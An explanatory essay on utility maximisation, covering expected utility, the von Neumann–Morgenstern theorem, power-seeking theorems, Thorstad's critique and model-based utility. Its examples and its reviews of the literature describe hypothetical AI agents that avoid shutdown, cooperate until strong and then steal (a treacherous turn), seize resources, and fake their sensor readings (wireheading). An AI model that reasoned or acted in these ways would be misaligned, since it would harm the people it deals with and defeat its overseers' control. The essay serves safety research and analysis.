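# How the definition of a utility function determines what a rational agent does

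## What does it mean to maximise a utility function?

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that an agent prefers. In decision theory, the study of rational choice in philosophy and economics, a rational agent that is unsure what will happen picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Economists apply the idea to consumers and to people buying insurance, and computer scientists use it to specify what a program should achieve. The agent's choice depends heavily on what the function scores, so two equally rational agents who know the same facts can act in opposite ways if their functions rank outcomes differently.

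Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, traces the idea of maximising utility to letters about gambling that Pascal and Fermat exchanged in 1654, in which the quantity to maximise was money. But the same sum matters less to someone who already has plenty, so in the eighteenth century Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer independently replaced money with utility.

### Expected utility

An agent is whatever makes the choice, such as a person, a firm or a machine. An outcome is a way things may turn out, described in enough detail to include everything the agent cares about. A strategy (technical papers call it a policy) is a rule for what to do in every situation. In a one-off choice, it is a single act. The agent's beliefs are the probabilities it gives to the facts outside its control.

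The expected utility of a strategy comes from multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. With states of the world s₁, s₂ and so on, this is

EU(A) = p(s₁) · u(A in s₁) + p(s₂) · u(A in s₂) + …

To maximise a utility function under uncertainty means to choose a strategy for which this sum is as large as possible.

Thoma's example is a choice between living on a boat for a year and staying in her home town. A year on a seaworthy boat has utility 200 for her, a year on a boat that suffers storm damage has 20, and staying at home has 100 either way. She thinks the boat has a 50% chance of being seaworthy. The boat's expected utility is 0.5 · 200 + 0.5 · 20 = 110, against 100 for home, so she should go. The boat has the higher expected utility as long as she thinks its chance of being seaworthy is above 4/9, or about 44%. If a storm damages the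 boat, she gets 20 and would have done better at home, but her choice was still rational given what she believed when she made it.

### The utility function, the beliefs and the options

Suppose a workshop owner installs a program to run the machinery and tells it to "make paperclips". That instruction doesn't specify a utility function, so assume the simplest one that fits, which is the number of clips made by the end of the week. The program can run the old press, which reliably turns the week's wire into 1,000 clips, or fit a new die, which yields 2,000 clips if it is sound and none otherwise. If the die has a 60% chance of being sound, fitting it has an expected utility of 1,200, compared with 1,000 for the old press, so the program fits the die.

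If that probability is 40% instead, the new die's expected value falls to 800, and the program runs the old press, even though its goal and equipment haven't changed.

The available options matter just as much. Suppose the program can also inspect the die, which uses up enough wire for 100 clips, and then use whichever tool is better. This is a full strategy because it specifies which tool to use for each possible result of the inspection.

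| Strategy | Clips if the die is sound | Clips if it is flawed | Expected clips, 60% sound | Expected clips, 40% sound | Chance of at least 1,000 clips, 60% sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the old press | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Fit the new die | 2,000 | 0 | 1,200 | 800 | 60% |
| Inspect, then choose | 1,900 | 900 | 1,500 | 1,300 | 60% |

Inspection is the better choice at both probabilities, as it is whenever the chance of a sound die is between 10% and 90%. Outside that range, the program can already predict whether the die is sound well enough that the wire is better used to make clips.

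The last column uses a different utility function. Suppose the owner has one customer, who needs only 1,000 clips, and utility is 1 if the order goes out complete and 0 otherwise. The old press then scores 1 and the other two strategies each score 0.6, so the program leaves the new die in its box without inspecting it. Only the utility function has changed, but an observer could easily mistake this choice for timidity or ignorance of the new die. A single act is therefore weak evidence about an agent's goal unless we know what the agent believes and what else it could have done.

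### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

So far we have taken the utility numbers as given. At the start of the twentieth century, a group of economists called the ordinalists doubted that these numbers meant anything. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, they accepted that a person who chooses tea over coffee gets more utility from tea, but saw nothing in the choice that could show how much more. Without those amounts, we cannot calculate an average, so we cannot apply the rule of maximising expected utility.

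Frank Ramsey solved this problem in 1926 by looking at choices between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday destination. This person is offered a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are adjusted until the two options seem equally good. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

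The method works only for preferences that hang together in certain ways. The theorem that spells these out takes its name from von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). It concerns an agent's preferences over lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with stated probabilities, and it has four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
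- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, there is some lottery between A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If the agent likes B at least as much as A, then it likes a lottery with some chance of B and otherwise C at least as much as the same lottery with A in B's place.

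An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

The proof builds the function. Give the best outcome utility 1 and the worst 0. By Continuity, every outcome in between is exactly as good as some lottery between best and worst, and the chance of the best outcome in that lottery becomes the outcome's utility. Take any complicated lottery and swap each prize for its matching best-or-worst lottery; by Independence the swap leaves the agent indifferent. Only two final outcomes now remain, and the overall chance of getting the best one equals the expected utility of the lottery one started with. Since the agent prefers a larger chance of the best outcome to a smaller one, it ranks lotteries by expected utility. (The argument also assumes that the agent looks only at the final probabilities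 of a multi-stage lottery. Some presentations list this as a fifth axiom.)

Each of the axioms can be disputed. The usual defence of Transitivity is the money pump: an agent that prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will pay to trade A for B, B for C and C for A, and end up with what it started with but less money. Completeness is harder to defend, because an agent may have no view on how two very different outcomes compare. Many people insist that they would not accept any chance of death for $10, which would violate Continuity, but the same people will accept a small risk of death by crossing a road to pick up a $10 bill.

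The best-known problem for Independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In one version, one of 100 tickets is drawn at random. Many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Yet many also prefer $2,500 on 33 tickets to $2,400 on 34, with nothing on the rest. No utility function fits both choices. Taking the certain $2,400 requires 0.34 · u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 · u($2,500) + 0.01 · u($0), and taking the 33 tickets requires it to be smaller. Whether people who make both choices are mistaken or Independence is too strong a requirement, they are not maximising the expected value of any function of the money they win.

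Another objection is that the theorem takes probabilities as given. In an online discussion, *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, one participant argues that this suits casinos better than the wider world, where an agent has to work out the probabilities itself. Another replies that a few agreed probabilities, such as those of fair coin tosses, are enough to measure the rest. For example, if an agent is indifferent between a 60% chance of a prize and getting the same prize if it rains, it gives rain a probability of 60%. The statistician Leonard Savage went further in 1954 by giving axioms from which both the probabilities and the utilities follow.

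### Why replacing u by 2u + 5 changes nothing

The theorem fixes the utility function only up to a positive affine transformation (also called a positive linear transformation), which means we can multiply every utility by the same positive number and add the same constant to each. If we replace u with 2u + 5 in Thoma's example, the seaworthy boat goes from 200 to 405, the damaged boat from 20 to 45 and home from 100 to 205. The boat's expected utility is then 225 against 205 for home, so she still sails. In general, because the probabilities add up to 1, the expected value of a · u + b is a times the old expected utility plus b, which keeps the options in the same order when a is positive.

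Temperature works the same way. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so whether one temperature is "twice as hot" as another depends on the scale, as does whether one outcome has "twice as much utility" as another. Changing the scale does not change the ratios between differences. The step from home up to the seaworthy boat is 1.25 times the step from the damaged boat up to home, on both the old numbers and the new ones.

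A utility function for an agent that faces risk has to get the spacing between outcomes right as well as their order. If the utility of the seaworthy boat falls from 200 to 150 and the other two utilities stay the same, the order doesn't change, but the boat's expected utility drops to 85 and Thoma should stay at home.

### Consistent preferences can have any content

The axioms restrict only how an agent's preferences fit together. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible can satisfy all four, and so can an agent that wants every paperclip destroyed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate. Thoma concludes that, for anyone who thinks some ends are irrational in themselves, expected utility theory is at best an incomplete theory of practical reason. The theory also does not favour selfishness,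 because if a person cares about a stranger's welfare, that welfare counts in the person's utility function.

We can therefore predict almost nothing about what an agent will do just from knowing that it is rational. We also need to know its particular utility function, its beliefs and its options.

### Description, component and standard

People use "utility function" for three different things, and arguments about rational agents often slide from one to another.

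Saying that an agent maximises a utility function can be just a way of describing its choices. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows only that an agent with suitable preferences chooses as if it were maximising some function, whatever goes on inside it. Philosophers disagree about whether a utility function represents anything more. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, contrasts a formalist view, on which the function merely redescribes a ranking, with a realist view, on which the strength of a preference is a psychological fact that the ranking helps to reveal. A description can also fit an agent's choices without correctly explaining them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, even an agent that satisfies all of Savage's axioms may have beliefs and desires quite unlike the ones the mathematics assigns to it. The description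 may also fit too easily to be informative, if every program behaves as if it maximised something.

A utility function can also be a component of a program. A programmer writes a scoring rule into the code, and the program scores each option and chooses the highest. But an agent can score well on a utility function without containing one, and may even score better that way. Thoma points out that people who are bad at calculating expected utilities may get closer to the best choice with rules of thumb.

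Finally, a utility function can be a standard that a designer applies from outside the agent. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian define an agent as a rule that turns everything it has perceived so far into an action. The agent and its environment together produce a state history, the sequence of states that the world passes through, and the utility function assigns that history a number. They describe the function as "external to the agent and its environment" and add that a copy of it inside the agent is optional. One of their examples is a mail-sorting machine, which the designer judges by how accurately it sorts, how many letters it rejects and whether it jams. The machine can meet that standard by running a fixed sequence of recognition procedures. Only some programs will run fast enough on a given machine to be useful. A chess program that finds the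 perfect move after its clock has run out scores nothing, so Russell and Subramanian ask for the best program that the machine can run.

In the workshop, all three functions could differ. The owner might judge the program by the number of usable clips it makes over a year. The program might contain a rule that scores each setting of the press by the clips it should produce in the next hour. An observer who has watched the program for a month might find that the function that best describes its choices also includes a penalty for changing dies, because the program's estimates are too pessimistic about changeovers. Saying that this program "maximises its utility function" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify which function we mean.

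### Utility and reward

Reward is a number that a learning system receives step by step, in training or in operation. In reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward, an algorithm adjusts the system so that it becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high reward. Utility ranks outcomes, while a reward is itself an event in the world, and the system that receives it need not value it. (Decision theorists sometimes use "rewards" for the prizes in a lottery, which is a separate usage.)

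Suppose the owner trains the workshop program with a reward of 1 each time a clip passes a counter on the chute. The trained program might choose as if it valued clips, objects passing the counter, or a press that never stands still. Each of these fits the rewards it received, as long as clips, counts and a busy press always occurred together during training. A designer can define utility as the sum of all rewards, but that only sets the standard by which the designer judges the program. To find out what the program prefers, one has to look at how it chooses when a higher count and more clips require different actions.

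## Can different strategies maximise the same utility function?

Different strategies can maximise the same utility function because the best strategy also depends on the agent's beliefs and options. The same goal can lead to trade in one situation and to theft in another. Several strategies can also tie for best. Conversely, agents with very different goals often do best by the same means, and some researchers have tried to prove that gaining power is one of these means.

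### Trading and seizing

Suppose the workshop program, whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes, has run out of wire and a neighbour has plenty. If the program trades for wire, it makes 70 clips for certain. If it tries to seize the neighbour's stock, it makes 100 clips with probability p and none otherwise.

The expected utility is therefore 70 for trading and 100p for seizing. Trading has the higher expected utility when p is 0.5 (70 against 50), seizing does when p is 0.9 (90 against 70), and the two are equal when p is 0.7.

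The program's goal is always the same. A single strategy, "trade if p is below 0.7 and seize if it is above", covers every case except the tie at p = 0.7.

The program acts on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. If its chance of success is 90% but it estimates 50%, it trades. If the chance is 50% but it estimates 90%, it seizes the wire and makes 50 clips on average instead of the 90 it expected. The neighbour can therefore protect the wire by fitting a good lock or by putting up a sign that convinces the program there is one.

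The best strategy also depends on what other options are available. Suppose the neighbour could supply the same amount again next week, but won't deal with a thief. Two weeks of trade yield 140 clips, which beats a single haul of 100 even if the theft is certain to succeed. But if the program can also seize the machine that makes the wire, and so make 100 clips in each week, seizing yields an expected 200p clips and is again the better strategy whenever p is above 0.7.

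### Ties among best strategies

When p is exactly 0.7, trading and seizing both have an expected utility of 70, so the program has no reason to prefer either. Choosing between them at random, with any probabilities, also has an expected utility of 70. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) allows for this by assigning each goal a set of one or more optimal strategies.

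Something other than the utility function then has to settle the choice. The program might take the first option on its list or pick one at random. The choice matters a great deal to the neighbour, even though the expected number of clips is the same either way.

A designer could tell the program to break ties in the neighbour's favour, but that would help only at an exact tie. At p = 0.71, seizing yields one more expected clip than trading, so the rule does not apply.

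Exact ties in utility are common when a utility function ignores part of the world. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled this in 2015, and Thorstad (2024) sets out their model in detail in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. The model divides the universe into regions, and the agent can move resources between them. Its total utility is the sum of its utilities for the regions. A "cheap lunch" is a way of acting in a region that returns all the resources the agent puts in and sometimes yields more.

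"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" proves two theorems about a region to which an agent is indifferent. First, if the agent has an optimal strategy and can also harvest resources from the region without disrupting the rest of that strategy, the combined strategy is also optimal. Leaving the region alone and harvesting it can therefore both maximise the same utility function. Second, if the harvest lets the agent gain any utility elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. In the workshop, a program with no use for scrap metal might or might not empty the neighbour's scrap heap. If it can turn the scrap into one extra clip without losing any elsewhere, it will empty the heap.

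### The treacherous turn

Now suppose the program meets a different neighbour each month, so that stealing from one doesn't spoil trade with the next. Its chance of a successful theft is 50% in the first month and rises to 90% by the end of the year as it gets better equipment. The program trades for months and then starts to steal, though its utility function hasn't changed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this pattern a treacherous turn when an AI system cooperates with people while weak and turns against them once strong. The system doesn't have to malfunction or change its goal for this to happen. Its earlier cooperation is poor evidence of what it values, because a program that cares about the neighbour would also trade in the early months. The two programs behave differently only when they believe they could get away with theft.

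An agent may put off conflict even after it has become better than trade. The Arbital wiki entry *Convergent instrumental strategies* says the agent should wait only as long as the gain from delay is larger than the loss. Delay may improve the agent's chance of winning, but in the meantime a rival may act first, an accident may happen, or some resources may run down.

For example, suppose seizing the wire would succeed with probability 0.8 now and 0.9 next month, and someone else takes the wire before then with probability q. Seizing now yields 80 expected clips and waiting yields 90(1 − q), so waiting is better if q is below 1/9, or about 11%. If q is 5%, waiting yields 85.5, so the program waits, even though seizing now would also beat the 70 it could get from trade.

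The argument holds only if the agent's chance of winning rises far enough, its utility function gives little weight to the people it would harm, and conflict is worth more than continued trade. According to Arbital, it is implausible that a very capable paperclip maximiser would keep living things around to trade with them. In the workshop, this means assuming that the program can take the wire-making machine as well as the wire. The shape of the utility function also matters, because a program that needs only 70 clips has nothing to gain from theft.

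### When different goals lead to the same strategy

If the program made staples instead of paperclips, and the same amount of wire made as many staples as paperclips, it would face the same choice between 70 for certain and 100 with probability p, so it would trade and steal in the same cases. Arbital uses this kind of comparison as a test: if a paperclip maximiser has a reason to do something that isn't specific to paperclips, agents with many other goals probably have the same reason.

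Philosophers distinguish final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve other goals. Paperclips are the program's final goal and wire is an instrumental one.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro drew up an early list of instrumental goals that he expected almost any capable goal-seeking system to have. He called them basic drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless something specifically counteracts them. The abstract on his website, Self-Aware Systems' *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), lists self-improvement, self-protection, acquiring resources, using them efficiently and, with some exceptions, protecting one's own utility function from change. Efficiency is perhaps the easiest to see. A chess program only has to improve its search algorithm once to benefit in every later game, and the same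 holds for a program that sorts mail.

Omohundro expected the drive for resources to bring conflict. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) describes ways to get resources that others already hold, ranging from trade and manipulation to theft and murder. Which is best in a given case depends on a calculation like the one about the wire.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the best-known form of this idea, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The paper also defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom therefore thinks we should expect to know quite a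 lot about how a very intelligent agent will pursue its final goal, even though we will know little about what that goal is.

An agent whose only goal is to be switched off as soon as possible is an exception, because it has no reason to protect itself. An agent can also have a reason to gather wire without that being its best strategy, since another means may work better. The thesis therefore needs some account of how many goals favour a given means.

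In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow asks what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were selected at random. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving the agent's present desires. Turner and colleagues instead count goals directly.

### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Turner and colleagues asked whether people who worry about power-seeking machines are just projecting human instincts onto them. A small example illustrates the main idea of their answer.

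An agent has two moves. The first leads to an end state, A, where the agent stays for good. The second leads to a junction from which it can reach any one of three other end states, B, C or D. The agent cares only about where it ends up. We don't know its utility function, so we draw a utility for each end state independently from the same continuous distribution, which makes the probability of a tie zero. Each end state is then equally likely to be the best. The second move is the right one if the best is B, C or D, which has probability 3/4. With 99 end states beyond the junction, the probability would be 99/100.

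We can make the same point without random draws. Suppose the utilities are 10 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D, so the agent should make the first move. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four end states. The first move is best in the 6 where A gets the 10, and the second move is best in the other 18.

Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking a goal, considering every way of shuffling its numbers among the states, and counting how many of the shuffled versions favour each move. Whenever A is best, swapping its number with B's makes the junction the best move, and the swap never turns two different versions into the same one. So the versions that favour A can't outnumber those that favour the junction.

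The full theorem covers Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states and the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. Each state carries a reward, and the agent's utility is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. One move tends to be optimal over another if the options it opens up contain a copy of the other's options, meaning that swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. The theorem also places conditions on how the agent can reach the states involved.

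In such models, shutdown is often a single state that the agent can never leave. If an agent maximises its long-run average reward and has several other states it could settle in, most shuffles of the rewards therefore make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to a "game over" screen. If we keep the rules of the game and shuffle the rewards, most versions make it best to avoid immediate capture, even though few resemble the game's real scoring.

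They also define power, as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals from a given state s:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get from s onwards, R(s) is the reward at s, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Each step into the future multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the small example, if the utilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the agent cares only about the long run, A has a power of 1/2 and the junction 3/4.

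The move that gives an agent more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues describe a case in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The move to the more powerful state is optimal with probability only 1/3, against 2/3 for the other. The more powerful state keeps more possibilities open, but going there is a detour for most goals.

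Turner and colleagues say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. Their results assume that the agent follows an optimal strategy and can see the whole state of its world, and both conditions are unusual outside simple models. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory from optimal strategies to learned ones.

### Thorstad's objections

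The philosopher David Thorstad argues that these theorems give little support to the fear that AI agents will take power from humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- **Goal realization.** Some means would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal pursuit.** Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means.
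- **Catastrophic goal pursuit.** Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

The first claim doesn't imply the second. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The third claim is stronger still, since few people who want a salary also want to rule the world.

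The wire example illustrates his point. Suppose any attempt to rob the neighbour lowers the program's utility as much as losing c clips. Stealing is then worth 100p − c. At p = 0.9, the program still steals if c is 10 (80 against 70 for trading), but it trades if c is 30 (60 against 70). If c is above 30, it trades however strong it becomes. So neither the usefulness of wire nor a small amount of concern for the neighbour is enough to determine what the program will do.

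Benson-Tilsen and Soares's third theorem generalises this. If the agent's utility for a region can vary by at most c, and it can gain more than c elsewhere by harvesting that region, every optimal strategy extracts resources from it. Thorstad replies that designers choose how much weight each region gets, and would presumably give a large one to the region where people live. This protects the region only if the agent can't gain more than c elsewhere by harvesting it. If the agent's utility keeps rising with resources, a large enough gain outweighs any fixed c.

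Thorstad also objects that "power" as Turner and colleagues define it isn't the kind people fear. On their definition, an agent has power when it is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever those are, so an agent that wants to save the whales would seek power too. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they present this as an extrapolation from their results. I think Thorstad is right that it takes a separate argument to show that an agent that keeps its options open will also take other people's resources.

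Thorstad next objects to the shuffling. The agent with a utility of 10 for A goes to A, and the 18 shuffled versions that favour the junction don't affect its choice. They matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad compares this to a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. There may be many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most shuffles of his values would favour harm, but that doesn't make him likely to have such values. He didn't acquire his values at random, because he was brought up to have them, and he expects that a capable agent with reasonably good training wouldn't acquire its values at random either.

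Finally, Thorstad asks what would happen if designers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never leave. By Turner and colleagues' method of counting, an agent with almost any of the possible goals would do best to enter Dreamland, so making agents safe would be easy. If that seems too easy, it is presumably because a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. But then we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states, which also undermines the argument about shutdown.

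The small example shows how much depends on these assumptions:

| How the end states get their utilities | Probability that the move to the junction is best |
|---|---|
| All four independently, from the same continuous distribution | 3/4 |
| As above, but B, C and D always share one utility | 1/2 |
| As in the first row, but with A split into nine separate states | 1/4 |
| A uniformly between 0 and 1; B, C and D uniformly between 0 and 1/2 | 3/8 |

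Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They note that some shuffles may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but argue that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. In a later paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli speculate that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an agent, so most settings would produce agents that seek power. Thorstad objects that this goes well beyond what they have proved.

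The disagreement is therefore largely about how training and design select among possible goals, which the theorems do not settle. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a tendency to preserve options, but argues that disempowering people might close some off, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

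## Does utility depend on the world or on what the agent observes?

A utility function can score either the state of the world or only what the agent observes through its sensors. Both versions lead to the same choices as long as the sensors are accurate and the agent can't tamper with them. If the agent can tamper with its sensors, one that scores its observations may do best by faking them. Scoring the world removes that incentive, but the agent knows the world only through a model, so the utility function has to pick out the right things in that model.

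### A picture in front of the camera

Suppose a camera above the tray counts the workshop program's paperclips. The program can spend a day either making 100 clips, so that the camera shows 100, or printing a picture of 1,000 clips and hanging it in front of the lens.

| Plan | Clips the camera shows | Clips in the tray |
|---|---|---|
| Make clips | 100 | 100 |
| Hang the picture | 1,000 | 0 |

The program hangs the picture if its utility is the number of clips the camera shows, and makes clips if its utility is the number of clips in the tray. Neither version is working from incorrect information. The one that hangs the picture already has the information that the tray is empty, so telling it this would not change what it does.

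The owner could try to make faking harder. Suppose the picture stays up with probability p, and the camera shows an empty tray if it falls. The picture then has an expected utility of 1,000p for the program that scores the camera image, so that program makes clips if p is below 0.1. A second camera might bring p that low, until the program finds a way to hang pictures that raises p above 0.1 again. The picture has an expected utility of 0 for the program that scores the tray, whatever p is.

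An agent whose utility function scores the world has no reason to fool itself, but others can still fool it. If a neighbour secretly hangs the picture, the second program will also believe it has 1,000 clips.

### The delusion box

Much of the theory on this subject concerns AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run it exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over these weighted environments.

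AIXI's reward arrives as part of each observation, so its utility depends on what it observes. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would therefore find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users were trying to train it to do.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), formalized this worry by placing a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent. The box is a function that converts the observation the environment sends into the one the agent receives. It initially passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it at every step. They ask which of four agents would use the box. All four resemble AIXI and differ only in what they score and how they weight the future.

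| Agent | What gives it utility | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in each observation, between 0 and 1 | Yes, to show a reward of 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to show those observations at once |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next observation | Yes, to show a sequence that is easy to predict |
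| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out environments it had thought possible | Not consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent decides whether to use the box by comparing expected utilities. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but goes unused. If the agent tries to use the box, it expects at least P, because a real box yields a reward of 1. If it doesn't try, it expects at most rP + (1 − P), because the reward in a world without a box is at most 1. Using the box is therefore better whenever P is above 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds if r is 0.5.

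The goal-seeking agent needs even less confidence to choose the box if the honest route is slow, because the value of its goal halves with each step. If the honest route needs four steps and the box can produce the right observations in one, the box is better whenever P is above 1/8.

The knowledge-seeking agent has no such use for the box, because it learns nothing about the environment behind the box from observations it wrote itself. Yet its utility also depends only on its history of actions and observations. So a utility function that takes observations as input rewards faking them only when the agent can produce the high-scoring observations itself.

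Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This is hard to accept as a general solution, because a knowledge-seeking workshop program would assign no value to clips themselves and might take the press apart to learn how it works.

An agent that deludes itself may still be dangerous if the environment can change its code, a case Ring and Orseau also consider. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can then collect full reward for as long as its code stays intact, so in a simplified case its best strategy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box, which it could get by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

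Ring and Orseau offer arguments rather than full proofs, and they assume that the agent has explored enough to be confident that the box exists. An agent that never discovered the box would have no reason to use it.

Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, after rats that neglected to eat because they could stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains through a wire. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines it as manipulating the measurement of reward instead of pursuing what the reward was meant to encourage. It also occurs in practice. In a small experiment in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), trained agents relieved their own "need" signal and left the task unsolved.

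Like the prediction-seeking agent, an agent that minimises a quantity called free energy prefers actions that lead to highly predictable inputs, according to *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025). The paper favours a different objective, interactivity, which discourages simple, predictable states.

### Utility computed from a learned model

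In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed that an agent should infer what the world is like and assign utility to the world it infers. He thinks people already do this. For example, he cares about his dogs when they are out of sight, and because he can't hear them, he believes they are resting in the kitchen. Changing what he sees by watching a film doesn't change that belief.

His method works as follows:

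1. During a training period, the agent acts and observes in order to learn how its environment works. It adopts the model q for which P(h | q) · 2^(−length of q) is highest, where h is its history so far. This favours short models that make the history likely.
2. The designer's utility function contains a specification of what matters, such as a description or photographs of paperclips. An algorithm searches the learned model for something that matches.
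3. Since the agent is usually unsure about the parts of the world it can't see, it averages over the possibilities: u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z), where z is a possible sequence of hidden states.
4. The agent chooses the actions with the highest expected utility, using this u.

Suppose the workshop program makes clips all morning and hangs the picture at noon, so the camera shows 1,000 clips. The program's model gives an 80% chance that the tray holds 50 clips and a 20% chance that the press jammed and the tray is empty. The utility of this history is 0.8 · 50 + 0.2 · 0 = 40, and the 1,000 clips on camera add nothing to it.

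Hibbard's agent still calculates utility from its history, because it has no other information. But it uses its observations as evidence about the tray, whereas the earlier program tried to maximise the observations themselves. It matters that the history includes actions, because the camera showing 1,000 suggests a full tray unless the history also shows that the agent hung a picture.

In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, a variable in the environment is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent gets a utility of 1 for each step at which it correctly predicted the value, and 0 otherwise. If it watches the variable, it is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the other, so its average utility is 0.75 · 1 + 0.25 · 0.5 = 0.875.

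The agent also has a delusion box that can make its sensor show either value. If the agent keeps the box on, it loses track of the variable and guesses correctly only half the time, so it leaves the box off. If the utility function compared each guess with the sensor reading instead of the variable, the box would guarantee a score of 1.

For this to work, the agent has to learn that the variable and the sensor reading are different things. Hibbard explains that it can learn this by overriding its sensor for a step or two and then stopping. The sensor then returns to its earlier value. Something other than the sensor must have stored that value, so the model needs a separate variable for it. Similarly, if the workshop program takes down its picture and the camera shows 50 clips again, the program has evidence that the tray exists independently of the camera image.

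Hibbard notes that an agent with an accurate model of a completely predictable environment no longer needs its sensors, so it has no incentive to keep watching. It would lose nothing by covering its sensors, but it would gain nothing either, because a fake observation doesn't raise its utility. A wrong model is more dangerous, and in a shorter account, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of someone who models a pistol as a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

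More seriously, the agent has to find paperclips inside a model that it learned. The specification may match nothing in the model, or several things at once. Hibbard accepts that his method needs prior assumptions about the environment, and expects that designers can make good ones for agents that act in the physical world. His examples don't test this, since each has only a few variables and a specification that matches exactly one of them.

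The workshop program's model might contain the weight of the tray, the length of wire bent so far and the pattern of light on the lens, with none of them labelled "paperclips". If the owner specifies clips with photographs, the closest match may be the pattern of light. The program would then hang the picture again, even though its utility is now a function of the world, because the light on the lens is also part of the world. To avoid this, the specification has to match the clips themselves. Hibbard leaves the details of matching to other research.

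### When the agent adopts a better model

Even a correct match may not last, because the agent's utility function may refer to things in a model that the agent later replaces with a more accurate one. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers this problem, using "ontology" to mean the agent's model of its environment, including the things and states in that model. If nothing in the new ontology clearly corresponds to what the agent valued, the agent faces an "ontological crisis" and can't plan until it resolves the crisis.

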